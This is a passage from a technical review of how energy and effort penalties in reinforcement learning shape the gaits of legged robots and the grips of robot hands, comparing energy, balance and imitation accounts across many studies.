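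Viability is difficult to measure directly, so Shafiee and colleagues used four stand-ins. They measured how much stride duration varied, how much the body rotated, and the hardest sideways push the robot could take without falling in any of about 50 attempts. They also measured the distance between the robot's support and its capture point, the spot on the ground where it would have to step to come to a stop. Beyond a certain speed, the trot did better than the walk on all four measures and used less energy per metre. The viability and energy accounts therefore predict the same gait change at about the same speed, and the flat-ground experiment cannot distinguish between them. The researchers also imposed each gait in that experiment, so the robot did not switch gaits on its own.

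Tests with gaps in the ground do distinguish the two accounts. The researchers removed the links between the oscillators and trained the robot to cross eight gaps, each 14 to 20 cm wide, with 14 cm of ground between them. The robot trotted up to the first gap and then began to pronk, with all four feet landing together. Its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and the peak forces on its feet increased, so neither saving energy nor sparing the legs explains the change. The strides became more regular, with the variation in their duration, relative to the average, falling from 0.38 to 0.31. A policy trained in this way also ran on a real A1, which crossed gaps of up to 30 cm at 1.3 m/s, though the researchers supplied the positions of the gaps in advance.

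They then trained 64 policies, one for every combination of zero, low, medium and high weights on viability, energy and peak force. The best policy had a high weight on viability and low weights on energy and peak force, and it crossed 99.25% of 2,400 gaps. A policy with a medium weight on viability and zero weight on the other two crossed 98.67%. Medium or high weights on energy sharply reduced success, and the robot never moved when viability had zero weight.

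That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. A robot can avoid falling on flat ground by standing still. The viability term in this experiment rewarded forward progress, so the runs without it show that a robot needs a reward for moving. Srinivasan and Ruina likewise had to fix the speed of their point-mass walker before minimizing work gave sensible results.

The rise in cost of transport is open to a similar objection. It compares trotting on flat ground with pronking over gaps, whereas the energy account concerns which gait uses the least energy on the same ground. When Shafiee and colleagues forced the robot to keep one gait across gaps, it succeeded 48% of the time with a walk, 25% with a bound and 13% with a trot. Kordos and colleagues claim only that energy selects among gaits that already work, and few gaits work over these gaps. Cost of transport also did not always rise. It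 fell after the change in two of the other policies that succeeded more than 98% of the time, although their reward had no energy term.

Shafiee and colleagues add that the pronk suited the particular gaps they used, and that gaps placed differently under the left and right legs would probably have led to another gait. The experiment is good evidence that terrain can rule out the most energy-efficient gait, but weaker evidence that avoiding falls is the universal reason for changing gait, which they suggest only as a possibility.

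For flat ground, some supporters of the balance account argue that cost of transport reflects stability, because an unsteady gait needs constant correction, which uses energy. Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*, saw instability and energy use rise together on an A1. Up to 0.4 m/s, a simulated walk used 59% as much energy as a trot. Above that speed, the walk became unstable and its energy per metre rose sharply, so either energy use or balance alone would have been a reason to change gait at the same point.

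Practice may also explain part of the horse data. Horses usually trot within a certain range of speeds, and Hoyt and Taylor trained them only briefly to trot outside it. Shafiee and colleagues imitated this by training policies for a narrow range of speeds and then lengthening or shortening the robot's stride by hand. The robot's cost of transport rose steeply outside the speeds it had practiced, much like the horses'. Policies trained on a wide range of speeds had flatter curves. If a horse is practiced in each gait only up to the speed where it habitually changes, the two energy curves may cross near that speed regardless of what first caused the habit. But an explanation based on practice alone would also have to account for why, on Wickler's slope, the crossing point and the horses' switching speed fell by about the same amount.

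### The cheapest gait is seldom the steadiest

In *AllGaits*, Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2024) trained a single policy to perform every common four-legged gait on a simulated Go1, nine in all, from the walk to two kinds of gallop. They imposed each gait through the required footfall timing, which switched every three seconds during training, and the reward had no term for style. They then tested each gait with 100 combinations of body height, foot lift and foot position, at 28 speeds from 0.3 to 3.0 m/s.

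The walk had the lowest cost of transport up to 0.9 m/s. From 0.9 to 3.0 m/s the pace had the lowest, with the amble second. The trot never had the lowest once each gait could use its best posture, so by this measure the robot resembles a camel or a giraffe more than a dog.

The ranking changed with the measure:

| What to minimize | Low speeds | High speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per metre | Walk | Pace |
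| Rotation of the body | Trot | Bound, then pronk at the very highest speeds |
| Joint acceleration | Varies | Amble |

The amble had the lowest joint acceleration at high speeds but rocked the body more than any other gait. At low speeds, the trot used only slightly more energy than the walk and kept the body much steadier, which would matter for a robot carrying something fragile.

Robots that learn without an imposed gait nearly always trot, even though the walk and the pace use the least energy. Bellegarda and colleagues attribute this to the other terms in the reward. Most training programs also reward a steady body, smooth joint motion, limited forces, time in the air for each foot, and feet that stay under the hips. The last term alone can determine the gait. The Go1's center of mass lies behind the middle of its body, so most gaits use less energy when the feet step slightly behind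 the hips. With the feet centered under the hips, the trot used the least energy at low speeds.

The follow-up study with eleven gaits supports the same conclusion. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert let a policy coordinate its legs freely, it took long, slow steps and had the lowest joint acceleration in most conditions. The policy may have favored smooth joint motion over energy efficiency and steadiness, although the researchers had not specified that priority.

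People who favor the energy explanation can accept most of this. A robot that trots because its reward favors a steady body doesn't contradict the claim that minimizing energy produces a different gait at each speed, and in AllGaits the most energy-efficient gait did change with speed. In practice, though, policies that learn a gait and energy savings together are sensitive to the reward weights, as *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) notes. The AllGaits energy figures also come from simulated flat ground without sensor noise, and all the most energy-efficient styles lifted the feet only 2 cm, so low that they would catch on rough ground.

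A harder problem for the energy view is that dogs and horses rarely prefer the gait that used the least energy. A similar result appears in *Muscle-Driven Predictive Physics Simulations of Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Horse*, where an optimized horse model with muscles switched from a walk to a faster gait at about 2.25 m/s, within the 2.08 to 2.55 m/s expected for a horse of its size. But it switched to a pace or a tölt (a running gait in which the feet land one at a time), whereas most horses would trot.

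One answer is that the trot saves energy only for certain bodies. *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support* treats an animal as a stiff back that receives a brief push from the ground at each end. If the animal's mass lies mostly between its shoulders and hips, so that its body pitches easily, the trot requires the least work. As speed rises, the canter becomes the gait that requires the least work because it spreads the work over three pushes per stride. The model can explain the trot as a way to save energy, but according to the paper it departs considerably from reality and does not explain the gaits animals use at the highest speeds.

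### Copying recorded motion

Engineers can also make a robot move naturally by training it to imitate an animal's recorded movements. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, using 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that paced, trotted, cantered and turned in place. They first adapted the recordings to the A1 robot's proportions.

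A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the dog's motion from the robot's. It looks at two successive moments, s and s′, and outputs a number D. Training pushes D toward +1 if the pair comes from the recordings and toward −1 if it comes from the robot. The robot then earns a style reward

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the robot's motion as the dog's (D = 1), 0.75 when its output is midway between the two (D = 0), and 0 when it classifies the motion as the robot's (D = −1). The full reward weights style at 0.65 and following the commanded speed at 0.35. The two networks train together, so the discriminator gets better at telling the robot from the dog as the robot's motion becomes more like the dog's. Because the discriminator compares moments rather than whole recordings, the robot doesn't have to follow any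 one clip from beginning to end.

Escontrela and colleagues compared a robot trained to imitate a dog with robots trained on two other rewards. One, trained on the task reward alone, moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, too violently to try on hardware. The other was trained on a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward that had 13 hand-written style terms. The robot that imitated the dog followed the commanded speed and had a lower cost of transport than either of the others, though its reward had no energy term. It also changed gait with speed, pacing at 0.8 m/s and trotting at 1.7 m/s, and in one run it went from a pace to a canter.

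This is the best evidence that natural, economical movement does not require an energy penalty. It is less clear that saving energy plays no part. Escontrela and colleagues describe the recordings as an energy-efficient prior, because the dog already moved economically and the robot learned some of that from it. Neither of the other two rewards was mainly aimed at low energy use, so the comparison does not show whether imitation would beat a policy like the one Fu and colleagues trained.

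A robot that copies a dog's movements may also not gain the dog's energy efficiency. Schperberg and colleagues trained a simulated A1 to track a dog's joint and foot positions and compared it with an A1 that learned without recordings. The robot that copied the dog used more energy per metre at nearly all speeds, and they suggest that copying animals may work less well for robots with only three joints per leg. Their method used no recordings and moved a foot only once it had left an ellipse on the ground beneath the hip. The ellipse and the timing of the steps were chosen for low energy use. At low to medium speeds, this method improved on the energy use of the robot trained without recordings by 50.4%. Above 0.6 m/s, the ellipse shrank almost to a point, so the robot had to step constantly, and both learned policies used slightly less energy than this method.

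The two results are compatible. Tracking a dog's joint angles forces the robot to copy movements that suit the dog's body, while a discriminator only requires each short stretch of motion to resemble the dog's, which leaves the robot room to adapt.

### Walking without motors

Some two-legged machines, called passive dynamic walkers, walk with no motors or controller. The engineer Tad McGeer showed that a simple pair of legs can walk down a shallow slope powered only by gravity. The body passes over the planted leg while the free leg swings forward like a pendulum. When the free foot lands, the impact wastes some energy, and the drop in height over the step replaces it. If the two amounts match, the next step is the same as the last, and small disturbances die out. Their gait comes from the lengths and weights of their parts, not from training.

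Later builders added small motors to supply the energy that had come from the slope, and their machines walked efficiently on level ground. These designs are hard to apply to a modern humanoid, which has dozens of joints and must turn, change speed and recover from shoves. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) therefore uses the slope only in training. Its robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 33 kg and has 29 motorized joints.

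The simulated ground stays flat, but the program adds a force to every part of the body, as if gravity were tilted 5° forward. This force supplies about 28 joules per metre, the robot's weight times sin 5°. The motors of the ordinary robot do about 147 joules of mechanical work per metre at 1 m/s, counting both pushing and braking. In the forward-walking experiments, the full tilt lasted for about the first 4,200 of 15,000 training rounds, then shrank steadily to zero by round 8,300. The remaining 44% of training used normal gravity.

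While the tilt lasted, two extra reward terms applied. One penalized only positive work, the work of a joint that pushes in the direction it is turning, and left braking free. The other rewarded any forward speed within a broad band. Choi and colleagues trained five robots with each combination and measured cost of transport afterwards, on flat ground with no help:

| Temporary help in training | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
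|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 0.579 |
| Speed band | 0.449 | 0.558 |
| Speed band and tilt | 0.439 | 0.534 |
| Speed band and work penalty | 0.422 | 0.510 |
| All three | 0.405 | 0.491 |

With all three, the saving grew from 6.8% at 0.5 m/s to 15.2% at 2.0 m/s, and the robot followed the commanded speed as well as before. The tilt changed which gait the robot ended up with, but did not make it learn to step any sooner. With 8° of tilt, however, one of three robots failed to learn, and a robot that trained under a permanent 5° tilt used about twice as much energy per metre at 2.0 m/s once it had to walk on level ground.

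Defenders of the energy view can reply that the work penalty saved more energy than the tilt did. All the robots also finished training under the same reward, which included a small energy penalty, so the ordinary robot could have used the lower-energy gait but failed to find it. Fu and colleagues' single policy similarly failed to find a lower-energy gait at high speed and kept trotting. On this reading, energy is still the quantity to minimize, and knowledge of the body's mechanics helps the search. The work penalty also needed the speed band, without which some robots saved work by pushing themselves along on one leg.

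Choi and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to what makes a walk look natural. They trained the G1 to move in all directions, with and without the temporary help, and with and without a discriminator that had learned from 127 recordings of people walking. In simulation, the temporary help alone cut cost of transport by 3.8%, the recordings alone by 11.7%, and the two together by 18.7%. With the recordings alone, the robot failed to start moving in 16% of episodes when told to walk forward, compared with almost none for the ordinary robot. Adding the temporary help reduced that to 4.6%. When the real robot walked forward, the help reduced cost of transport by 16.3% with the recordings and by 4.5% without them, though the 4.5% reduction is within the variation between trials.

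The temporary help reduced the energy used for walking, but policies trained with and without it were hard to tell apart by eye. Training with the recordings also reduced energy use, and it visibly changed the gait. Robots trained without the recordings walked with bent knees, while those trained with them stood more upright and swung their arms more naturally.

Even the natural-looking walk did not divide work among the joints as human walking does. In people, the ankle supplies about 40 to 50% of the positive power of walking, partly because of elastic tendons. Training with the recordings doubled the ankle's share in the G1, but only from 5.4% to 10.8% of the total for the hip, knee and ankle. Most of the work still came from the hips. The G1 has no tendons, and the discriminator scores how the body moves, not which joints do the work.

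## What happens to the gait when parts of the training are removed

In an ablation, researchers repeat the training with one part removed and see what changes. If the robot no longer learns the gait without the energy penalty, that set-up needs the penalty, although another set-up might manage with something else in its place. If it fails to learn the gait when the penalty is kept but some other part is removed, the penalty is not enough by itself.

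### Training without the energy cost

Fu and colleagues removed the power term from the reward and retrained their A1 robot. All the resulting policies made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. The researchers consider such policies unusable on hardware because joints that move this fast can burn out their motors. The tapping emerged because, under the remaining reward terms, a robot that reached its speed this way scored no lower than one that walked.

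Other robots develop different gaits when trained without an energy penalty. The Go1 that Liang and colleagues trained bounced, and the Go2 that Kordos and colleagues trained bounded. Liang and colleagues penalized high-frequency commands and Kordos and colleagues limited joint acceleration, which probably prevented tapping. The rest of the training therefore determines which wasteful gait appears. Adding an energy penalty produced a more economical gait in all three cases.

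*Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* reports the largest effect. It splits the control of an AlienGo, a robot with about twice the mass of a Go1, between two policies. Every half second the upper policy sets eleven features of the gait, including the timing between the legs, the stepping frequency and the height of the body. The lower policy, already trained to follow such settings, moves the joints. Removing the energy term from the upper policy's reward raised the cost of transport in simulation from 0.73 to 8.5 at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s on flat ground, and by a factor of 11 to 20 across all speeds and terrains. Many combinations of the eleven settings keep a robot moving at the right speed, and without the energy term little in the reward favors the efficient ones.

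The A1 that learned from recordings of a dog moved efficiently with no energy term, so an energy penalty isn't necessary for every kind of training. The ablations support only the narrower conclusion that when a robot is rewarded only for speed, something has to discourage wasted movement, and a penalty on power does this.

Fu and colleagues also report that the energy penalty can replace several others that engineers often use, which penalize torque, sudden changes in torque, slipping feet, fast joints and large actions. All five quantities decreased during training, although none was in the reward. This evidence is weaker than the ablation because an untrained robot flails, so some of the decrease would probably occur with any reward that leads to steady walking.

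### Training with the energy cost on flat ground

Fu and colleagues also trained robots with the energy cost but without the small bumps in the ground. All ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, and the two robots they picture have tilted bodies. The reward was the same as in the successful runs, so the energy cost alone was not enough to produce a natural, stable gait.

On a perfectly flat floor, a robot saves energy by barely lifting its feet, and it can lean to one side without penalty unless it leans far enough to end the episode. Bumps catch low feet and tip over a robot that leans. Fu and colleagues found that training on bumpy ground produced higher steps and a more robust gait. The bumps thus work much like a penalty on poor balance, although the reward contains none. So in the best-known experiment for the energy view, the terrain also favors stable gaits. A supporter of that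 view could fairly answer that animals evolved on uneven ground too.

Liang and colleagues got a walk and a trot without bumps, by training on flat ground with extra penalties on posture and smoothness. That combination can still fail on another robot. The AlienGo researchers also trained a single policy with Liang and colleagues' energy reward at half its usual weight, and it used so little torque that the real AlienGo sank into a crouch. The same reward, at its full weight in training, had worked on the lighter Go1 and, in simulation, on the much heavier ANYmal, so the robot's mass alone does not explain the crouch.

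Training only on flat ground also generalizes poorly. At speeds below 0.5 m/s on rough ground, the AlienGo's cost of transport was 5.0 when its upper policy had trained only on flat ground and 1.8 when it had trained on rough ground. At higher speeds the difference was only 13 to 35%.

### Four ingredients and twelve runs of each variant

Kordos and colleagues designed their training so that they could take out one part at a time. It has four ingredients:

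- The *task* is a reward of up to 1 point per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate.
- The *operational limits* are bounds that the real Go2 should not exceed: 20 N·m of torque at each joint, a joint speed of 25 radians per second, a joint acceleration of 800 radians per second squared, a cap on how fast the commands change, and a body tilt of 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees).
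- The *energy cost* is absolute mechanical power, with a final weight of 0.008.
- *Terrain vision* gives the policy the height of the ground at 143 points, 8 cm apart, around the body.

No term mentions footfalls, time in the air or how high a foot should lift.

Unlike an ordinary penalty, the limits scale down both current and future rewards. If a joint exceeds its torque limit, the program treats the episode as having some chance of ending at that moment. The chance is 25% multiplied by the ratio of the excess to the largest excess in recent training. For example, if a joint applies 23 N·m, which is 3 N·m over the limit, and the largest recent excess is 6 N·m, the chance is 12.5%. The reward for that step and the weight of all later rewards then shrink by an eighth, so the same excess reduces the robot's total reward more when it has more reward still to earn.

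Reinforcement learning results vary by chance because the network starts from random numbers and explores at random, so Kordos and colleagues trained each main variant twelve times and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval. Every run used the same simulator, terrain, commands and amount of training. The terrain had slopes, stairs, platforms and random bumps at ten levels of difficulty. A robot moved up a level when it crossed more than half of its patch, and down when it covered less than half the distance it should have. The average level a variant reached measures how well it handled this course, but not the height of the obstacles it could climb.

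| Training | Resulting gait | Cost of transport on flat ground | Terrain level | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four ingredients | Trot | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.19 m/s |
| No energy cost | Bound | 1.18 | 3.7 | 0.17 m/s |
| All four, plus gait priors | Bound | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.23 m/s |
| Gait priors, no energy cost | Bound | 0.94 | 3.3 | 0.26 m/s |
| No terrain vision | Probing with one front leg | Too little walking to measure | 1.4 | 0.54 m/s |

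The cost of transport, averaged over speeds from 0.6 to 1.6 m/s, has a confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.29 with all four ingredients and 1.12 to 1.24 without the energy cost, so luck in a few runs cannot explain the difference. Removing the operational limits produced motions that the real robot could not safely perform.

### Energy against gait priors

In simulation, the bounding robot reached a higher terrain level and kept closer to its commanded speed than the trotting one, so the energy penalty made the robot worse at the task. Kordos and colleagues measured this effect by training with a range of energy weights. Heavier weights steadily lowered the cost of transport and gradually lowered the terrain level, but the robot learned to walk at every weight they tried. The runs also varied less at heavier weights.

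The gait priors in this experiment were a required time in the air for each foot and a required number of feet on the ground at once, both enforced in the same way as the operational limits. Without an energy penalty, these priors saved some energy, cutting the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.94. But with an energy penalty, the priors kept the robot bounding, and it used about 50% more energy than the trotting robot and handled rough ground less well. Kordos and colleagues tried air times of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, and none restored the trot.

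Kordos and colleagues conclude that gait priors are unnecessary and can get in the way. The first claim is well supported for this robot, but the second applies only to the two priors they tested. A term that rewarded diagonal feet for moving together would hardly have prevented a trot, though it would have built the trot into the reward. They also compared their training with a conventional reward in the style of Rudin and colleagues, which included a gait prior. The conventional reward produced a cost of transport of 0.64 at a similar terrain level, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about gait priors in particular.

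Like the Go2, Boston Dynamics' Spot and the ANYmal C learned to trot in simulation, with costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33. The researchers changed only the operational limits, to suit each robot's motors, and the energy weight, which they scaled with the robot's mass.

### Terrain vision and the height of a step

On rough ground, an energy penalty favors low steps, which use little energy but catch on obstacles. With terrain vision, the robot lifted its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground. The robot trained without an energy penalty lifted its feet high everywhere. The trot was also less regular on uneven ground, where the ground contact of diagonal legs overlapped only 56% of the time, compared with 81% on flat ground. The legs still moved in diagonal pairs, but the timing varied from step to step.

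Without terrain vision, the robot held one front leg far out in front of its body and felt for obstacles with it. Kordos and colleagues take this as evidence that vision makes the energy penalty compatible with rough ground, but their supplementary test makes that reading doubtful. When they removed both vision and the energy penalty, the robot again reached level 1.4. The blind robot did badly on this course with or without the penalty, so the test shows that this form of training needs vision, but not whether the penalty adds to that need.

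Blind robots trained in other ways can cross rough ground. Fu and colleagues' A1 crossed rocks and loose planks without a camera. It had contact sensors in its feet and a second network that estimated friction, load and similar conditions from its recent movements. These additions may account for the difference.

### The trot and the bound on a real robot

Kordos and colleagues then ran both policies, with no further training, on a real Go2 at a commanded 1 m/s. An onboard laser scanner mapped the ground, and a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position. Each test had five attempts, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in.

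| Course | With the energy cost (trot) | Without it (bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 12% ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 10 cm step, 20 cm step, 25% ramp down | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The trotting robot also managed a single 10 cm platform in all five attempts. On flat ground its cost of transport was 0.73, about half the bounding robot's 1.49. In simulation the reduction was three quarters. The researchers use these figures only to compare the two policies, because torque and joint-speed readings from the real robot are noisy.

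The policy that did better on rough ground in simulation did worse on real obstacles. The robots made only five attempts per course, but Kordos and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The bounding robot had no foot on the ground for 22 to 26% of the time, while the trotting robot always had at least one foot down. A robot in the air cannot correct a mistake until it lands, so it can tolerate little delay from real motors and sensors. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the trotting robot's speed error grew from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s and the bounding robot's from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s.

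The energy penalty does not include stability, but it led to a gait that was steadier on hardware, which matters for the dispute over balance. A robot may therefore look as if it had learned to balance when it had only learned to save energy, or the reverse.

### One gait at every speed

Kordos and colleagues' robot trots at every speed, whereas the robots trained by Fu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues walk at low speeds. Kordos and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they penalized power over time, while Liang and colleagues penalized energy per metre. A penalty on power does little to push a slow robot away from a trot that already works.

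The AlienGo study partly supports this explanation. Its upper policy used Liang and colleagues' energy term and changed from a pace at low speeds to a four-beat walk and then to a trot. But its lower policy could already perform all these gaits, so the upper policy only had to choose between them.

The tilt limit is another possible cause. It stayed in force in every variant that kept the operational limits, and the trot was the steadiest gait at low speeds on the simulated Go1 of Bellegarda and colleagues. Requiring the robot to stay within 6 degrees of level may therefore have favored a trot regardless of the energy penalty. The trot may not have been the most energy-efficient gait available, since it never was on that Go1 when each gait could use its best posture. Kordos and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that a trot is the economical gait at their speeds, while their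 own experiment shows that it uses much less energy than a bound.

### What the energy cost decides

The energy cost most reliably removes movement that does not help the robot reach its destination. It removed tapping, needlessly high steps and, in Kordos and colleagues' robot, the time spent in the air. Liang and colleagues' simulated robot wandered less with the energy cost, so it was better at following a half circle of 2 m radius. That robot also trotted on rough slopes, where it had bounced without the energy cost.

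Terrain determines how high the robot must lift its feet and how regular its steps can be, and in Fu and colleagues' training it also kept the body upright. Sensing determines whether the robot can take high steps only where it needs them. Operational limits rule out motions that save energy only in the simulator, and the limit on tilt may favor some gaits over others. Whether the gait changes with speed seems to depend on the energy formula and on whether training explores more than one gait.

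### Separating energy from balance

None of these ablations removes balance while keeping everything else. Shafiee and colleagues came closest with their gap-crossing robot, but their viability term also rewarded progress. In an early version of the study, which had 27 policies, every policy with a high weight on energy stood still, so comparing the extremes of the experiment means comparing a moving robot with a motionless one.

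A different approach is to let a robot that already knows many gaits choose among them for a single objective. Humphreys and Zhou (2024) did this in *Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion*, using an A1 that could stand or use any of seven gaits. They trained one policy to minimize cost of transport, one to minimize motor torque as a share of its maximum, one to minimize the mechanical work done on the body, and one to keep the feet on their planned schedule, their measure of stability. They trained a fifth on all four objectives.

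Humphreys and Zhou then compared the policies with data from horses, dogs and opossums as speed rose on flat ground. The energy policy switched from trotting to running too early and more abruptly than animals do. The stability policy mixed slow, fast and unusual gaits with no clear transition. Only the fifth policy resembled the animals on every measure, though the torque policy matched Farley and Taylor's horses better. They conclude that no single quantity explains how animals choose a gait. However, the energy policy is a poor test of the view that animals choose gaits to save energy, because it had also trained on rough ground, where hopping saved energy. The four measures also overlap. On rough ground, high torque went with badly timed footfalls, so a policy that avoids one tends to avoid the other.

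Bellegarda and Ijspeert got a clearer separation, since only their energy policy used the ordinary walk and only their steadiness policy trotted. Their robot had learned its eleven gaits under a reward that penalized both power and body rotation, and they note that the rankings depend on that reward. The method also starts from predefined gaits, so it can show which gait suits which purpose but not why a robot that learns without them ends up trotting.

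A direct test would train robots from scratch with the energy cost on or off and the balance terms on or off, with a dozen runs of each of the four combinations. Every robot would have to keep the same speed, so that none could save energy or stay upright by standing still. Runs without the balance terms would have no tilt limit, no penalty on rotation and no rule that ends an episode when the body leans, but an episode would still end when the robot falls. All runs would use the same mildly bumpy ground. Because training tends to settle on the first gait that works, some runs should also start from a walk, a trot or a pace.

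The comparison should use speeds at which the gait that uses the least energy differs from the steadiest gait. For Bellegarda and colleagues' Go1, the walk uses the least energy and the trot is steadiest at about 0.5 m/s, while at higher speeds the pace uses the least energy and the bound is steadiest. If minimizing energy produces the gait, robots trained with only the energy penalty should walk at the low speed and pace at the higher one. If balance produces it, robots trained with only the balance terms should trot at the low speed and bound at the higher one, and adding the energy penalty should change little. If the robots trot at both speeds under every combination, neither account explains the trot, and the most likely reason is that a trot is easy for the learning program to find.

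## Effort costs in arms and hands

Effort penalties affect arms differently than legs. A walking robot has to touch the ground and keep supporting its weight, but an arm bolted to a table can stay still without falling over and can avoid contact by never reaching for the object. Once a hand holds something, its motors must keep applying torque although nothing moves, so the choice between penalizing torque and penalizing mechanical power matters more than it does for legs.

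### Holding a cup still

Suppose a robot holds a 0.5 kg cup between two fingertips, with its forearm level. The cup weighs 0.5 × 9.81 = 4.9 newtons, and friction carries all of it. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each fingertip must press with at least 4.9 newtons. A finger joint 10 cm from the fingertip must then supply at least 0.49 N·m. The elbow, 30 cm from the cup, needs another 1.47 N·m to support the cup's weight. No joint turns, so the mechanical power is zero however long the robot holds the cup.

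The table adds up the penalties for the two fingers and the elbow, ignoring the weight of the arm itself.

| What the robot does | Squared torque | Absolute mechanical power |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the cup with the forearm level | 2.6 | 0 |
| Does the same but squeezes twice as hard | 4.1 | 0 |
| Holds the cup with the arm hanging straight down | 0.5 | 0 |
| Puts the cup on the table | 0 | 0 |

A torque penalty favors holding an object with the loosest grip that does not slip and keeping the arm close to the body. If the penalty is large enough, it favors letting go of the object. A power penalty encourages none of this and would not discourage the hand from crushing a cup.

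The two penalties also favor different speeds when the arm lifts the cup. Lifting it 30 cm takes about 1.5 joules against gravity, whether the lift lasts one second or three. A power penalty slightly favors the slower lift, which wastes less energy on speeding up and braking. A squared-torque penalty favors the faster lift, because the penalty accumulates for as long as the arm carries the load and is about three times as large for the three-second lift.

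A motor that pushes without turning still heats up. Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model of electrical power to the left arm of the G1 humanoid. By their figures, the 1.47 N·m needed at the elbow to hold the cup produces about 0.85 watts of heat in the motor's windings. Heat can end the task, as in *The Open Ant* (2026), where researchers put a heavy load on a small legged robot so that its joints could not move, and kept commanding torque. The motors reached their 72 °C limit and shut down after about half an hour. *Olaf* (2025) describes a robot built as an animated character, whose neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds. When the researchers added a reward term for temperature, the policy used less torque well before the motor got hot and followed the commanded head movements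 almost as accurately.

### What people minimize when they reach

When people move a hand from one point to another, the hand follows a roughly straight path, and its speed rises and falls in a bell shape. Countless other movements would also reach the target, so researchers have looked for a cost that this one minimizes. The minimum torque-change model, from 1989, proposes

C = ∫ Σ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt

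where τᵢ is the torque from the i-th muscle and the integral runs over the whole movement. Its predictions agreed with measured hand paths in several situations. The model penalizes sudden changes in torque and leaves steady torque free, so holding the cup would cost nothing. In robot training, its closest relative is the penalty on change in action. Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026), in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*, still use the model to predict how people reach.

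Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, started from a different observation. People reach their goals reliably, yet hardly ever repeat a movement in detail. In their theory the brain does not follow a path fixed in advance but corrects the movement as it goes, so as to minimize the sum over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x describes the state of the body and the target, u is the control signal to the muscles, and Q and R are weights. The second term is an effort penalty. Because corrections take effort, the best strategy corrects only errors that interfere with the task. The elbow's position may vary from one attempt to the next as long as the finger lands on the target.

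Human data have not settled which cost is right. According to *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback*, models that minimize jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), torque change, muscle effort or metabolic energy have all described human movement reasonably well in their own experiments. The study compared minimum effort with minimum jerk for people handling a complex object. The two costs predicted different movements at first, but fitted people's movements equally well once the model included the arm's stiffness and damping. Katayama (2026), in *Muscle-level evaluation of the minimum muscle-stress-change model in human three-joint reaching*, adds that the jerk and torque-change models do not specify how the muscles divide the work. Human reaching therefore supports the energy view less strongly than horse gaits do, because researchers could measure which gait uses less oxygen.

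### Turning an object with the fingertips

Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, trained a hand with both kinds of effort penalty at once. They used an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and sixteen motorized joints, and trained it in simulation to turn objects about a vertical axis with only its fingertips. The reward is

r = r_rot − 0.3·‖q − q_init‖² − 0.3·‖v‖² − 2.0·τᵀq̇ − 0.1·‖τ‖²

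The first reward term is the object's turning speed, capped at 0.5 radians per second because without a cap the policy spun the object as fast as it could and neglected stability. The next two penalize moving the fingers away from their starting pose and letting the object slide. The last two penalize mechanical power, signed as in the A1 experiments, and squared torque.

The hand learned a finger gait that no reward term prescribed, in which some fingers let go, move and take hold again while the others support the object. Qi and colleagues attribute the gait to the energy and pose terms combined. The pose term is clearly necessary, since without it the hand did not learn to break and remake contact. The paper also reports that the energy and sliding penalties greatly reduced torque and unwanted motion and helped the policy work on a real hand, but it gives no figures for training without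 these penalties. Training on cylinders produced a stable gait with high finger lifts, while training on balls produced a fast one that failed on more complex shapes, much as training on flat ground gave the A1 a poor gait.

On the real hand, the policy turned objects heavier than 100 g by an average of 24 radians in 30 seconds, almost four full turns. A policy that could not adapt to the object managed 9.7 radians and used about 10% more torque. Both had trained with the same reward, so the comparison shows the value of adapting but gives little evidence about the effort penalties. The hand's torque also rose almost in proportion to the object's mass, which is more relevant to those penalties. A torque penalty encourages the hand to grip no harder than the object requires, while a power penalty alone would not.

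Later papers differ on whether a hand needs an effort penalty. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) penalizes both torque and work. A reward in *Text2Touch* (2025) also penalizes both, but only after the object has begun to turn. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) sets the torque and energy weights to zero. Its cable-driven hand learned to rotate a cube with three reward terms: turning speed, a penalty for dropping the cube, and a penalty on change in action. The penalty for dropping the cube equals the reward for turning it at 1 radian per second for five seconds. The penalty on change in action limits how far the motors must pull the cables in each twentieth of a second, a distance their top speed restricts.

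*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) gives the policy a number from 0 to 1 that specifies how hard to hold, and rewards it for matching that level rather than for using the lightest possible grip. This suits tasks in which the right force depends on the object.

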